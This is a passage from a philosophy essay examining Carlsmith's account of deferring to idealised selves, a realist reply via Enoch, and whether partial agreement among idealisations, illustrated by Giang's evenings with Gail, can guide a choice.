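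The third way is to use the idealisation that the person would choose after being idealised, which is circular. If the religious order had taught Oskar what to think, he would recommend its teaching as the best way to improve one's values. Any further check on the procedure would need checking too. Carlsmith says that if someone told him his values were whatever ten copies of him would agree on after a thousand years, he would wonder why it shouldn't be a hundred copies or a billion years.

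Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves can be useful advisers, but that people have to decide for themselves how far to defer to them. A friend of his worried that his own idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thought the friend was free to reject that self. Surely he was, but it seems important that he would have had a good reason to, namely that cruelty is terrible. He would presumably think that anyone who accepted such a self had made a mistake.

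### The realist's reply and partial convergence

A realist, who thinks there are truths about value that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, can explain that mistake easily. Enoch is such a realist and, as Manne and Sobel explain, holds that there are normative truths over and above the facts about the natural world. If he is right, a good idealisation tends to lead people to these truths, just as a good watch tends to show the right time. The members of Oskar's order can then be wrong about C even though they give it 10, and if two idealisations lead to different values, at least one of them may have failed to lead to the truth.

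This reply explains what it would mean for an idealisation to go wrong, but it doesn't help us much to tell when one has. We can check a watch against other clocks, which we have reason to trust, but we have to check a way of reflecting against our opinions about value, which came from other reflection. Realists like Enoch also have to explain why people's opinions would match truths that are separate from the natural world. A realist can still say we know some things about value, such as that cruelty is bad, and distrust any procedure that would lead us to deny them. But someone who already knew whether Gail's balance was better wouldn't need an ideal adviser to find out.

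People who aren't realists can also reply to Carlsmith that different idealisations may disagree about a lot and still agree about enough, a reply he takes seriously himself. He thinks it unlikely that many of his idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, and he expects torturing cats would be a mistake by the standards of all the plausible ones. Similarly, members of a group can disagree about the best voting system and all reject one that would make everybody worse off.

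Agreement isn't always a good sign, though. Williams thought agreement in science is impressive when the best explanation is that people are discovering how the world is. If all of Giang's idealised selves had spent years with Gail, they would probably agree about frivolity, but her influence would explain that just as well. Their agreement would mean more if they had reached it in different ways.

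Carlsmith's argument makes deferring to an idealised self safe only for people who have no firm values on the matter. They gain if the different idealisations agree, and they lose nothing if the idealisations disagree, because then no answer is better than any other. But the father who loves his children has a great deal to lose if he follows a procedure he chose more or less arbitrarily and it leads him to stop caring about them.

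Giang has much less at stake, and partial agreement may be all he needs. Suppose one idealised version of him has spent a year with Gail and wants him to spend 35 per cent of his free evenings on banter. Another has read widely about friendship and wants 20 per cent, and a third has simply thought about his life in a calm mood and wants 10 per cent. At present he spends none. A fourth version, who had spent the year in a silent monastery, might still want him to spend none, but he has some reason to give that one less weight, because it would have had no chance to find out what it was missing. The other three agree that he should see more of Gail, and he can start doing so without deciding which of them to trust. He would have to decide only if he wanted to spend more than 10 per cent of his free evenings with her.
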